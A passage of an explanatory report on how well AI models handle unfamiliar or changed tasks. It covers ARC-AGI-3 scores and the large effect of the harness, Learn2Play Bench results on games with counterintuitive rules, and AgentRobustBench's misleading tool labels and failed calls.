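$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right\}.$$

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize planned to stop agents at five times the human baseline. Under that limit, any completed level scores at least 4%, so an average below 1% means a model completed very few levels.

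When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without instructions. The best model scored 0.37% according to The Decoder, while Zeng and colleagues give 0.51% as the best verified score at launch. Slightly newer models did about as badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model of that name.

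In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. With the Standard harness, which is meant to treat all companies' models alike, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense older material when the conversation becomes too long. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

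| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at its lowest reasoning setting with the second harness than at its highest with the first. Access to its earlier work evidently mattered more than how long it reasoned before each move. Memory made a similar difference in the ten-ball version of the paddle game.

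GPT-5.6 Sol resembled Astra in this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features tripled Sol's score. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action.

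Which figure to use depends on the comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises widespread reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness too. But people playing these games remember their earlier reasoning without having to write it down, so 99.9% is probably the better guide to what a system can do when its users let it keep its memory.

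The change since March is very large by either measure. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. When the test came out, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than the median. In its notes, Astra recorded where objects were, which rules seemed to govern them and what it planned to do next. In a separate trial, it could also run its own code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, later added others for combat and for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. A DQN agent has no such check, so it can't tell that a rule has changed even while it keeps losing.

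By November 2026, other companies' models had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table has one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so it probably shows results from the more favourable of the two harnesses.

Many pretrained models still fail at new games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, two earlier tests in which a model infers a pattern from a few examples. It scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to learn new games by playing them. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.8% on the same three tests. So a model can be good at new static puzzles but almost unable to learn a new game. If these models ran on the Standard harness, part of the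 difference in scores may again come from lost memory.

### Rules that contradict common sense

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out most of what a model could have learned from text. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 20 text games in familiar settings with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. The agent sees the situation and a list of valid actions, but has to discover the rules from the results of its actions.

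Each agent played most games five times in a row and the five hardest games ten times. The researchers planned three trials per game, with no memory carried between trials. The model's weights never changed, so an agent could improve only by using what the harness kept from earlier attempts.

The table shows results with OpenCode, a general harness that lets the model run commands and write files. "Best" is the highest score in a trial, and "average" is the mean score over all attempts. "Gain" is how much higher the scores were in the last two or three attempts than in the first two or three. The scores are normalised so the games can be compared, and the hard games count for half of the total.

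| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
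| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

All 11 models improved with practice, and a control experiment suggests that they learned from earlier attempts. Kimi K3 gained only 0.3 points in a simpler harness that erased everything between attempts, but 16.9 points when the harness supplied the complete record of earlier play. Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without the record and gained 11.4 with it.

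A DQN agent needs millions of frames to learn an Atari game, whereas these models improved within five or ten attempts. They were still well short of mastery. Astra averaged 56 here, a few weeks after it had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the "top human" is whoever did best at that particular game, while the agents' scores are averages over trials. Picking the best player raises the human score, but Opus 5.5 still had a higher average over all attempts. People were better at recovering from setbacks. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the top three players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. People also varied their actions more from one attempt to the next.

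Agents tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 run concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept making the less valuable ones. Another Opus 5 run used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. When one combination failed, the method added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3 did better with the raw record of its play than with any of the four methods that condensed experience into lessons, probably because the raw record still contained the evidence against a wrong lesson. But with Opus 5, two of the condensing methods scored slightly higher than the raw record.

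Agents also sometimes failed even when they knew the rule. In a game about an inn, an Opus 5 agent correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but then assigned the safe rooms too early and had none left for a later guest. It planned better on the next attempt.

As on ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Opus 5's rose from 74.5 to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, close to the top human score. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to the models having trained with their makers' harnesses. If they are right, this is also a kind of brittleness, because a model scores lower when the program around it changes, even though the game is the same.

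These results do not show how much the models' expectations hurt their performance, because a hidden rule is hard to find even when it is sensible. Researchers could measure the effect of contradicting common sense by pairing each game with an otherwise identical version that has a sensible rule, such as hard work leading to promotion, and comparing how quickly agents learn the two.

### The same rule in a new setting

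Ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared learning in these games with a version where nothing changed. The numbers are average points gained per attempt.

| Model and harness | Setting stays the same | Setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
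| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode improved less than half as fast when the setting changed, but Opus 5 slowed by only about a seventh. Qwen 3.8 Max and Sol in Codex improved slightly faster, though the difference is small enough to be chance. An agent that starts with a high score has less room to improve, which may be why Sol has a lower rate in Codex than in OpenCode when nothing changes.

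The mistakes resemble those seen in CoinRun. Some agents used position as a shortcut, choosing the third dish on a menu because it had worked before, even though the menu had changed. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had inferred from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

A CoinRun agent's shortcut is stored in its weights, and removing it takes more training. Here the shortcut is in the notes or the record of play, so a capable model can detect that it has stopped working and drop it during the next attempt, though weaker models often did not.

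### Misleading labels and failed calls

The games above start from unfamiliar rules. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead alters ordinary tasks, which is closer to moving a wall in a known game. It takes 199 tasks in which a language model has to call a software tool with the right inputs, and changes them in 22 ways based on documented faults. The study tested 21 models, most small enough to run on a few GPUs.

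The size of the loss depended heavily on the kind of change:

- **Wording.** Typing errors, rephrased requests and rephrased tool descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5%.
- **Misleading labels.** Accuracy fell by roughly 40% when the text about a tool's cost or speed was misleading, for example when a wrong tool had "Fast" added to its name.
- **Failed calls.** Accuracy fell by roughly 30% when the first call returned an error, such as a time-out, and the model had to try again.

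Another group of changes added tools that resembled the correct one or had the same name. Zhou and colleagues call the misleading labels "reward" changes, because cost and speed can affect how good a choice is. In this report's terms, they are closer to shortcuts, because the user's request and the correct tool stay the same and only a cue to the right choice becomes unreliable.

A failed tool call is a change in dynamics, because the same action now has a different result. The right response is usually simple. Models received full marks if they retried with the correct tool, and none if they gave up or repeated a wrong call. Ghosh's maze agent, which keeps walking into the same wall, has a related problem.

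The losses from rewording may not be small on every task. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on another set of tool tasks, in which rephrased requests and altered sets of tools reduced performance by 13% to 19%.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. But the open models had only 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so none is comparable to Astra or Opus 5.5. The results show that pretraining alone does not remove this weakness, but they do not show whether the strongest current models still have it.

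Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomisation, training a model with 3 billion parameters on altered tasks instead of clean ones. It got 64.3% of clean tasks right, about the same as the version trained on clean data (63.8%), and kept about three-quarters of that accuracy on altered tasks. Although the training included no failed calls, it closed about 27% of the gap that failed calls had caused. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model became more persistent in general. Domain randomisation is therefore only a partial remedy here, as it is in games.

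### Which changes pretraining has made easier

These gains can be credited to pretraining only if the test games were really new to the models. ARC Prize keeps its test games private, so developers can't train on them. But it also publishes sample games, and a company could write thousands of similar ones and train on those. A high score would then be more like a Procgen agent's score on new levels from a familiar generator.

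With a specially built harness, a model can score high on known games and still fail on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one game with a harness designed by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In self-reported results, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They also reran games with low scores on a second, usually stronger model setting and kept the higher score. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. The private games may be harder, but the gap is still a reason to give more weight to private results.

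Practice on similar games could explain both the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months and Astra's lower scores on Learn2Play Bench. A simpler explanation is that models improved and Learn2Play Bench is harder. Testing models on new games in a format that no developer has seen would help show which explanation is right. Even if practice explains part of the gain, the private games still have different rules that the models must discover during play. DQN and PPO agents fail on much smaller changes than that.

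The simplest evidence of improvement comes from changes of wording, which mostly did not affect even small models. The strongest models can now also learn hidden rules within a few attempts, if the rules stay fixed and the harness keeps a record of what happened. In the paddle game, they would probably miss one or two balls in the wind and catch the rest. Pretraining helps less when a label, a past success or the model's own notes are no longer reliable. In those cases the cue looks as reliable as before, and only the results show that it has failed.

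Rule changes stated in plain words should be the easiest kind for a language model to handle. ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench don't test this because they hide their rules, but the reversed game of Nim shows why it would be worth testing. Both benchmarks also use deterministic games, which rules out opponents like those that beat KataGo by searching for its weaknesses.

These tests also don't require quick decisions. Kimi K3 used about 560,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at a Learn2Play game. That is acceptable in a game that waits for the player, but it would be too slow for Pong. For fast games and robots, developers often need a smaller policy trained on the task itself. If they start with a pretrained image-and-language model and train it on recordings from one camera position, the recordings leave the same kind of gap in coverage as the human laps did in Super Tux Kart,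 and the model's general knowledge may not fill it.

thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 beat other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. These are a company's claims about its own product, and they concern how many tasks the model can do rather than how brittle it is. Measuring brittleness would require running the same task twice, with the camera or an object moved the second time, and comparing the scores.
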